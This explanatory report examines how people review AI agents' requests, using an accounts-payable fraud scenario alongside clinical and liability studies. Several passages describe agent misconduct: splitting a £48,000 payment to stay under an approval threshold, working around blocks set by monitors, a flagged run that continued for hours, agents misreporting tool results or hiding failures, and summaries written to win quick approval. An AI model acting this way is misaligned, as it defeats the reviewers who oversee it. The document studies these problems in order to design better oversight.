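The information on a reviewer's screen matters a great deal when the reviewer has time to read it. It hardly mattered for Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per denial. Every statement in the request the clerk received to approve the £48,000 payment was true, but the clerk could not have learned from any of them that nobody had checked who owned the new account.

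### What a handoff should contain

The agent had already worked on this supplier's record, but the clerk was seeing it for the first time. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem between people, the authority gradient. The term comes from aviation and means a difference in rank, experience or ability large enough to interfere with communication. The more experienced person can assume the other knows the background and give an incomplete request. A junior may also notice a problem and not dare to mention it.

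A developer can guard against incomplete requests by deciding in advance what every request must contain. The reviewer needs to know what decision the agent is asking for, what it proposes and what the alternatives are, what it has already done, what evidence it relied on, what nobody has checked, whether the action can be undone, and how much time is left to decide. Here is the clerk's request before and after a rewrite to include this information.

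| Part of the handoff | Original request | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve payment of £48,000? | Should £48,000 go to an account this supplier has never used before? |
| Action and alternatives | Approve or refuse | Pay the new account, pay the old account, or hold the payment until someone has phoned the supplier |
| What the agent has done | Supplier record updated this week | On Monday the agent replaced the supplier's bank details because of an email. It has sent no money to the new account. |
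| Evidence | Known supplier, invoice matches purchase order | Links to the email with the sender's full address, both sets of bank details, the invoice and the purchase order |
| Not checked | (nothing) | Nobody has confirmed the new details with the supplier. Use the phone number on file since 2019, not the one in the email. |
| Reversibility | (nothing) | The bank may be unable to recover the money. You can restore the old bank details at any time. |
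| Time | (nothing) | Due at 5 p.m. today. Without an answer, the payment waits and the request goes to a supervisor. Each day's delay costs about £16. |

The rewritten question is about the account because the danger is there. The original question was about the amount, and the clerk could answer it correctly by comparing two documents the fraudster had never touched.

The clerk has to see the evidence in its original form. If a fraudster has deceived the agent, the agent's summary will repeat the deception, but the email itself may contain an odd sender address that a person would notice. Ordinary software can copy the address and the account numbers from the company's records, so the agent's mistakes do not affect the evidence.

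The list of what nobody has checked is the hardest part for an agent to write, because an agent that overlooked a check may overlook it again when making the list. A fixed checklist avoids this. For example, every change of bank details would carry the entry "phone call to supplier: not done" until a clerk recorded a call.

The new request takes about half a minute longer to read. That extra time is worthwhile for a payment to an unfamiliar account, but not for a routine payment to an account the supplier has used for ten years. Clerks would soon skim the full version if they saw it for every payment, so the developer should keep a short form for payments where nothing has changed.

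The rewrite also changes what the clerk can fairly be blamed for. A clerk who reads that nobody has phoned the supplier and has time to phone, but approves anyway, has little excuse. But if the manager keeps the quota at 120 approvals a day, the clerk knows that nobody has phoned and still has no time to do it. The company could later cite the warning as proof that the clerk knew, which could leave the clerk more exposed to blame than before the rewrite.

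### What hospitals learned from shift changes

Hospitals have tested whether a fixed format for handovers reduces mistakes. When doctors change shifts, the outgoing doctor tells the incoming one about each patient, and details can get lost. I-PASS is a format for this conversation, named after its five elements. Illness severity comes first, so the listener knows which patients are in most danger. The patient summary covers the diagnosis and treatment so far, and the action list sets out what the incoming doctor has to do and when. Situation awareness and contingency planning covers what might go wrong and how to respond. Finally, in synthesis by receiver, the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

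Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced I-PASS in children's medicine at nine North American hospitals and compared 10,740 admissions before and after. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Unpreventable injuries stayed at about the same level, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Handover conversations took an average of 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so longer conversations do not explain the improvement.

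The study did not compare these hospitals with others that kept their old handovers, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine. The hospitals also trained their doctors, had senior staff observe the handovers, and ran a campaign to keep the new habits going, so the format alone may have reduced errors less than the whole programme did.

Much of it would work with an agent as the sender. Putting the new account at the top of the request serves the same purpose as illness severity, and saying what to do if the supplier doesn't answer the phone is a contingency plan. Synthesis by receiver is harder to transfer. An outgoing doctor has examined the patient and can correct the incoming doctor's misunderstandings, but the accounts agent has never spoken to the supplier. If it has accepted the fraudulent email as genuine, it will confirm a clerk's mistaken summary. An outgoing doctor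 who leaves something out also has to face a colleague the next day, and the agent does not.

The clerk could still restate one fact before approving a request, such as how the supplier confirmed the new account. The office could reserve this step for the half-dozen requests a day that involve new bank details, because a clerk who had to do it for all 120 would end up copying phrases.

### How an honest agent can steer a decision

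Even an accurate request can push the reviewer towards one answer. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" more broadly, to mean AI companies delegating their own research to agents. They warn that a person who formally approves a decision may not have really made it, and cite a trial in which people chose an option 86% of the time when their agent had been secretly told to favour it.

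The trial comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They recruited 50 people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code. The cooperative wanted to know whether an advice programme had made its farms more productive, and whether to expand or discontinue it.

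In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. They chose whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and whether to study all the member farms or only those enrolled in the programme. They also chose whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more, and which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

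Participants agreed with the coin 86% of the time on the four choices, compared with about half the time expected if the agent had made no difference. When the agent disagreed with a side that participants had already taken, they switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The coin had a weaker effect on the final recommendation, an estimated 17 percentage points, which was too small to rule out chance. But the earlier choices shaped the numbers behind the recommendation. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

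Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that most participants did not describe the agent as an influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

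The agent could achieve this without lying. In 77% of decisions, it stated its preference before the participant took a position, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The result is limited as evidence about reviewers because the trial measured the agent's influence, not failure to catch errors. Both options were defensible, so a participant who followed the agent made no mistake and may have sensibly saved effort on a choice that seemed to matter little. The trial also used only one task and invented data, the participants were new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

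Ordinary agents have preferences even though they have no secret instructions to take a random side. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without any instructions, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If a company's reviewers all use the same agent, their decisions could therefore all have the same slant, even though a different person signs each one.

The clerk's decision differs because it had a right answer, which a phone call would have revealed. But the agent's summary similarly included reasons to pay and left out reasons to wait. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's opinion first. For the clerk, the argument for waiting would be that a fraudster posing as the supplier would send much the same email as a supplier who had changed banks.

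A summary can also be wrong about the agent's own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents misreported the results of their tools, concealed failures or gave reasons that had not driven their actions. They recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of what the agents did. They also predict that if a developer counts every approval as a success and trains the agent to get more of them, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired reviewers approve quickly. They present no data from a deployed agent to support this prediction.

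### When explanations help

Early experiments gave little evidence that having the agent explain its reasoning would help the clerk spot flaws. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

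Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found an exception in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced mistaken agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Following a route marked on a difficult maze, for example, is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that took more effort to understand helped less. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

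Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. This would explain the earlier failures, since reading the AI's reasons in those experiments may have been no easier than doing the task. Developers can therefore test any explanation by asking whether it makes a wrong answer quicker to detect.

If the agent writes "This payment appears genuine because the supplier is known and the invoice matches", the clerk can read it in three seconds but is no closer to knowing who owns the account. "These details came from an email. Here is the email, and here is the supplier's number from before it arrived" saves the clerk from searching two systems. Calling the supplier still takes twelve minutes, so the manager also has to give clerks time for it. An office could have one person make all the calls about changed accounts each morning, so that no clerk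 has to choose between a call and three approvals.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible scams. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent's explanations contributed significantly to their efficiency. But Bono works for Microsoft, and a good agent can raise average accuracy even if analysts accept its mistakes along with its correct verdicts. Testing whether the explanations help people catch errors would require looking separately at the cases the agent got wrong.

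*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals with different levels of expertise used the same agent for a data-science hiring test and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The sample is small, but a manager who ranks clerks by the number of payments they approve would put people who check this carefully near the bottom.

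### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer who finds a problem needs a way to act on it. The clerk's original screen offered only approve and refuse, and refusing might not have stopped the fraud. If the clerk refuses the payment but the fraudster's bank details stay in the supplier's record, next month's payment will go to the same account. A useful refuse button would also let the clerk restore the old details and block payments to the new account.

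A refusal should also stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. An agent trying to pay the £48,000 invoice might split it into five payments of £9,600, each below the £10,000 threshold, so no clerk would see any of them. Pistillo and colleagues note that automatic monitors usually block a single action, after which agents can and do look for ways around the block. The developer can prevent this by attaching the refusal to the invoice and the account, so that it covers every later payment attempt.

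Sending a request back is useful when the agent has made a mistake it can correct. If the invoice is for £48,000 but the purchase order is for £4,800, the clerk can return the request and point out the mismatch. The new version should show what changed. Otherwise the clerk has to read the whole request again, or may approve it assuming the agent has fixed the problem.

Asking for more information is different, because the payment may be legitimate. The question has to go to someone or something that can answer it. If the clerk asks the agent whether the email is genuine, the agent will probably examine the same email again and reach the same conclusion. It would be more useful to ask the agent to list the addresses used in every earlier email from the supplier. Only a call to the supplier can settle who owns the account, and the clerk should be able to pause the payment while making the call.

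Passing a decision upward helps only if the person above has more time, information or skill. At Peebles Media, Patricia Reilly passed the payment details to a line manager who then paid in a hurry. The clerk's supervisor should receive the original evidence and the clerk's specific doubt, such as "nobody answered at the supplier's number". A supervisor who received only a request for a second signature would have no more information than the clerk had at the start.

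The office also has to make these options usable. A clerk who worries about looking slow or difficult may not pass anything upward, especially if the supervisor complains about interruptions. This is the other half of the authority gradient that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which less experienced people don't voice their concerns. The manager's quota makes this worse because it counts approvals, so a clerk who spends twelve minutes on a call and then refuses the payment gets no credit for the work.

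### When time runs out

Sometimes the reviewer does not answer in time. The clerk may be ill, busy with other requests or still waiting for the supplier to ring back. The deployer has to decide beforehand what the agent will do in that case, and the best default depends on how harmful a delay would be compared with a mistake.

Suppose the supplier charges interest of 12% a year on late payments. One day's delay on £48,000 costs about £16, so holding the payment for a day is cheaper whenever the chance of losing the money is more than 16/48,000, or 1 in 3,000. If one in twenty account changes requested by email is fraudulent, a rate that might appear in the clerk's training materials, the expected loss from paying without a check is £2,400, so the agent should wait.

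Waiting is a safe default only if everything stops. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone ended it. They call this kind of delay a window of temporary, unintentional handoff, because the agent can keep acting until a person intervenes. In the accounts office, putting one payment on hold would achieve little if the agent kept paying other invoices to the same new account.

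In other settings, stopping is dangerous. A drone cannot hover indefinitely while it waits for its supervisor, and a patient may need treatment before a specialist is free. The developer then has to choose the least harmful action in advance, such as landing at the nearest safe place, and test it as thoroughly as the system's other functions. If every available action carries a serious risk, the deployer needs a second person on call.

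Some offices might prefer to let a payment go through unless someone objects by the deadline. This keeps suppliers happy but treats a clerk's absence as consent. The company should record that such a payment went out under the manager's default, without the clerk's name on it. If requests instead expire unless someone approves them, an overworked clerk could let difficult ones lapse, leaving honest suppliers unpaid, so someone should check how many requests expire and why.

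### Real choices and sham choices

Giving a reviewer more options does not necessarily give them more influence. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that flew itself until something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Control then passed to the participant, who had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all.

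The screen showed six actions in each of ten emergencies, but a simulated AI could grey out some of them as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always available. In the last one, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a bad result to judge. They then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on seven-point scales.

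Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about the situation. The groups with more than one option did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. The number of options also did not change how responsible participants thought the developer was.

The single-option group was also the only one that made more accurate decisions, as expected, because the AI had left them only the right answer. More surprisingly, reducing six options to two brought no detectable improvement. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also ask whether the law should require a human overseer in a system where the person improves nothing and has no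 real choice.

No available action could have prevented the final crash, yet participants who had several options felt more responsible than those who had one. They did not know their options were useless, and their ratings may partly reflect mistakes in earlier rounds. Even so, people seem able to feel responsible for a choice that could not have helped.

That makes it tempting for designers to keep reviewers feeling responsible by adding an option that changes nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and say they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. They count the option to reject every action as one, because it could not get the drone out of trouble. No group of participants used it in more than about 3% of decisions. The study did not compare real options with deliberately useless ones, so it cannot show how easily a sham option would fool people.

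Suppose the accounts screen offers "approve" and "approve and flag for audit". Either button sends the fraudster £48,000. A refuse button can be just as useless if the agent keeps resubmitting the request until somebody gives in. Having these ineffective options could also count against the clerk afterwards, as having unusable manual modes did against people in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments.

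A manager can find out whether an option is real by checking what happens when someone uses it. If clerks refused 40 payments last month and the company paid 38 of them anyway without new evidence, refusing has little effect. If nobody has passed a payment upward in six months, the manager could ask the clerks what they think would happen if they did. The participants in Faas and colleagues' study faced no such consequences. They were also not drone experts, and they rated only their own feelings, which may differ from the blame they would deserve or the decision a disciplinary panel would make.

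### Measures for the screen and for the office

Mitchell and colleagues collect many of the proposed remedies. They argue that overseeing automation gradually weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires, so developers and deployers have to support reviewers deliberately. Developers would change what reviewers see and when they see it, and deployers would change how reviewers work. Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of these measures. They take most of them from research on other kinds of automation and present a few as their own, so the strength of the evidence varies widely.

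| Measure | How an accounts office might use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's | Clerk judges the email before reading the agent's recommendation | Tested in experiments on AI advice |
| Approval before a serious step | Clerk approves every new bank account | Tested in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, where people approved most dangerous commands |
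| Automatic checks alongside the reviewer | Software compares the sender's address with earlier emails | Tested in the same experiment, where the classifier did far better than people |
| Planted errors | Manager adds harmless fake frauds to the queue | Established in airport security and medical laboratories |
| Tracking review times and refusals | Manager looks for clerks who speed up as the day goes on | Used in research on hospital alerts, where the figures are hard to interpret |
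| Tracking requests for more evidence | Manager checks whether clerks ask more questions about larger payments | New proposal, not yet tested |
| Comparing the agent's style with reviewers' fatigue | Developer checks whether summaries become easier to skim as clerks tire | New proposal, not yet tested |
| Breaks, rotation and practice without the agent | Clerks process some invoices by hand each month | Drawn from other work, with no trial on AI agents in the paper |

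Other fields already use planted errors. American airports project images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of security staff, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the assessor already knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run similar tests and report how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals from agents. They caution that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also do not fix the problem they measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest following a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining, but nobody has yet shown that this restores a reviewer's attention.

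Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to judge employees after promising to use it only to improve oversight. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for meeting it. If the manager starts praising clerks who spend longer on each payment, some will leave the request open while they do something else.

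Measures that slow reviewers down may also be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI. Others object that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a result, while someone overseeing an agent has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan. This difference would make adapting harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt, and some of the evidence they cite is users' own accounts of losing concentration.

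Their proposals for the reviewer's role depend least on a tired person's judgement. They say the company should choose reviewers who know enough to evaluate the agent's work, bar people from reviewing work if they benefit from its approval, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. The clerk's quota breaks the last two rules because every approval, even of a fraudulent payment, brings the clerk closer to the day's target. The manager could replace the quota with a limit on the number of requests each clerk receives, and count a completed phone call as finished work whether or not the payment goes out.

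## Who judges first, and what disagreement costs: clinical decision support

The accounts agent makes its recommendation before the clerk has formed an opinion. The company could instead have the clerk judge the supplier's email before seeing the agent's recommendation. It could also have the agent and the clerk judge each payment separately and send only their disagreements to a supervisor. Medical researchers have tested all three arrangements with clinical decision support, software that analyses a patient's data and suggests a diagnosis or treatment.

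*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, distinguishes two biases that could make it matter whether the doctor or the AI judges first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information, whatever its source. A doctor who decides before seeing the AI's answer cannot anchor on it, but one who trusts the AI too much may still abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI's answer differs.

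### AI first or doctor first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group gave the AI each case and could read its diagnoses before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers first, using ordinary references, and then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and criticised both. The doctor could then revise their answers. The cases came from real patients, and the markers did not know which group had written each answer.

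Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who consulted it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its advice. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance, although the AI-first group did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group (the paper reports both 87% and 90%).

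Anchoring on an answer that is usually right raises the average score, which can hide the harm in the few cases where the answer is wrong. Because the doctor-first group had written down their original answers, Everett and colleagues could count how often the advice helped or hurt. Scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

Letting the doctor go first caused a different problem. The AI's answers began to resemble the doctor's, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the doctor-first cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers. Similarly, if a clerk tells the agent that an email looks genuine and then asks for its opinion, the agent may do little more than repeat the clerk's view. The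 developer can prevent this by having the agent finish its analysis before the clerk enters anything.

Other evidence does not clearly favour putting the doctor first either. Everett and colleagues cite a radiology experiment, *Who Goes First?* (2022), as evidence that clinicians anchor on AI advice they see first. But *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a review of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Developers can also have the AI withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more cases of illness (false negatives).

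### How long each order takes

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the doctor-first group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the doctor-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

Radiologists' reading times vary more. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimated that checking the AI's marks after an unaided reading added 78 seconds per scan, while seeing them from the start saved 11. Neither estimate was statistically significant. The review adds that reading unaided first helps radiologists keep their skills, because they cannot read a scan independently once they have seen the AI's marks. AI can lengthen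 or shorten readings. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI lengthened the median reading from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 for a senior one. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, AI cut the median from 38 to 30 seconds when radiologists had to report every abnormality in the liver.

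The AI's output can also change how long a radiologist looks at an image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left untagged. When the AI warned them about a mammogram they had considered normal, they spent 99 seconds. Spending less time on the tagged mammograms makes sense, since most were probably easy to read, but it also leaves less time to notice a wrong tag.

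### A human second reader

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI replaces the first radiologist. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. These second readers could accept or delete the first reader's marks or add their own. The first reader was an AI in about half of the readings and a radiologist in the rest. Within each group, the second readers knew whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist in only half of the readings.

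Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI alone raised many more false alarms, correctly clearing 71.5% of healthy breasts while radiologists cleared 84.5%. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that in an ordinary screening population, where about six women in 1,000 have cancer, putting the AI first would increase recalls for further tests from 168 to 208 per 1,000 women.

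But the second readers did not simply defer to the AI. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Telling second readers who had made the marks raised their error-correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Before starting, they had read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes, which may have helped. An accounts office could easily give its clerks a similar page about the agent.

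The second readers were better at removing false alarms than at finding what the first reader had missed. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 misses. Unlike a false alarm, a miss has no box on the image to draw the second reader's attention. The clerk had the harder task of finding a miss, because the agent's summary contained no warning to accept or reject. One of the study's authors works for the AI's manufacturer, and the results apply to one product at one setting.

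### Independent readings and an arbitrator

If the AI and a person judge separately, neither can anchor on the other's answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement using 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. The AI and one specialist each decided whether a photograph showed disease. If they agreed, their answer stood; otherwise, a second specialist decided.

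The saving in human work is simple to calculate. If α is the proportion of photographs on which the first two readers disagree, the number of human readings per photograph is

two human readers and an arbitrator: 2 + α

AI, one human reader and an arbitrator: 1 + α

In the study, the AI reduced human readings per photograph from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11. An office with 120 payments a day and disagreement on 5% of them would need 126 human checks a day with an agent as one of the readers, and 246 without one.

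For diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, two humans and an arbitrator found 97.4% of cases. When the AI replaced one human, teams found between 95.9% and 96.8%, which was not a significant difference. Specialists disagreed more about age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Humans alone found 84.5% of those cases, and teams with the AI found between 84.2% and 95.0%, depending on which specialists took part.

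This arrangement amounts to a majority vote among three readers. If the AI raises a false alarm, both humans have to call the photograph healthy to overrule it. If the AI misses a disease, both humans have to spot it. When the first human misses it too, that reader agrees with the AI and the second human never sees the photograph. Arbitration therefore corrected between 90% and 97% of the AI's false alarms for diabetic retinopathy but only about half of its misses. For macular degeneration, it corrected between 2 and 20 of the AI's 67 misses.

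Separate judgements catch more errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If the agent and the clerk each miss 10% of frauds for unrelated reasons, they both miss only 1%. But if the same convincing emails fool both, they could both miss nearly 10%, and because they agree, those payments would never reach the supervisor. The clerk needs information the agent does not have, such as what the supplier says on the phone.

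Baek and colleagues reconstructed all of this from stored readings. Their arbitrators had judged each photograph without knowing that anyone disagreed about it, whereas a real arbitrator might side with a colleague or with the machine. The correct answers also came largely from the same three specialists, which probably makes the all-human team look better than it was. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the AI.

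### How jurors treat a radiologist who overruled the AI

Whether a doctor follows an AI may also depend on how others will judge that choice. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues studied such judgments in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

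The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, what it had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong. Brown University reports these results for the brain case.

| What jurors read | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use an AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
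| The AI also missed the bleeding, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans an AI calls normal that are actually abnormal. If an AI calls 1,000 scans normal and 10 of them show bleeding, its false omission rate is 1%. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, so learning that it makes mistakes makes them more sympathetic to the radiologist. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), he said error rates also helped radiologists who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

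Hindsight may be part of the explanation. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist for missing it. But an AI's warning comes before the harm, so jurors have some reason to expect more of a radiologist who received one.

How much more they should expect depends on how often the warnings are false. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, 304 of the AI's 420 marks were false alarms, even though more than a third of the women had cancer. A radiologist using that system would have to dismiss most of its marks to do the job well. A juror who hears only about the one correct mark would not know this. In the accounts office, each warning could include how often similar warnings have turned out to be real fraud, to help both the clerk and anyone who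 later judges the clerk's decision. Ignoring a very reliable warning would count against the clerk, and probably should.

### One reading or two

Bernstein and his colleagues then asked whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty by reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer. Nature Health published the study in March 2026, following a preprint titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about the same brain case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that should not be given to someone with a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage.

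In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it, and reached the wrong conclusion both times. After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings.

That 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had not used an AI. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but reading the scan first may remove most of the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI.

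The reason is less clear, because the two versions differed in both the number of readings and whether the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that does not fit the story well, since the radiologist overruled it. Jurors may have thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice but saw the AI's result both times, could help separate these explanations.

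The study also covers only one kind of mistake. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist if the AI missed the bleeding too, just as the accounts agent missed the fraud.

### Accepting and rejecting advice in the United States and Germany

The earliest of these experiments was about treatment rather than diagnosis. Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would be safest if they kept to standard care, whatever an AI recommended. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction in March 2020 on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults.

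Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with US and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while in the United States a jury usually decides. A higher rating means participants found the decision more reasonable.

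| Who judged | Accepted standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice, gave standard dose | Rejected standard advice, gave unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

The physicians' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious misprint. All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it did not clearly protect the doctor. The Americans surveyed in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in any of their groups.

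A doctor who rejects standard advice in this story also gives an unusual dose, so the low rating may partly reflect the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. In 2020, Americans rated both the unusual and the standard dose 1.22 points lower when the AI had advised against it. In 2023, both gaps were 0.42, so the penalty for disagreement appeared again but was about a third as large. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the samples may have differed. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their American participants, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing.

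The German results are more mixed. Physicians rated the unusual dose 0.76 points lower when it went against the AI's advice, but the standard dose only 0.24 lower, which could be chance. Among German adults, the gap was 0.07 for the unusual dose and 0.30 for the standard dose, and only the second was statistically significant. Physicians were also the most lenient group overall. They came from four university hospitals and may not resemble the experts a court would appoint.

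Participants in both studies read one short story about one drug, whereas real jurors would hear opposing experts, as Tobia and colleagues point out. They also note that legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of being found at fault afterwards. A doctor who is almost certain that the AI's advice will hurt a patient should reject it, even if accepting it would look better in court.

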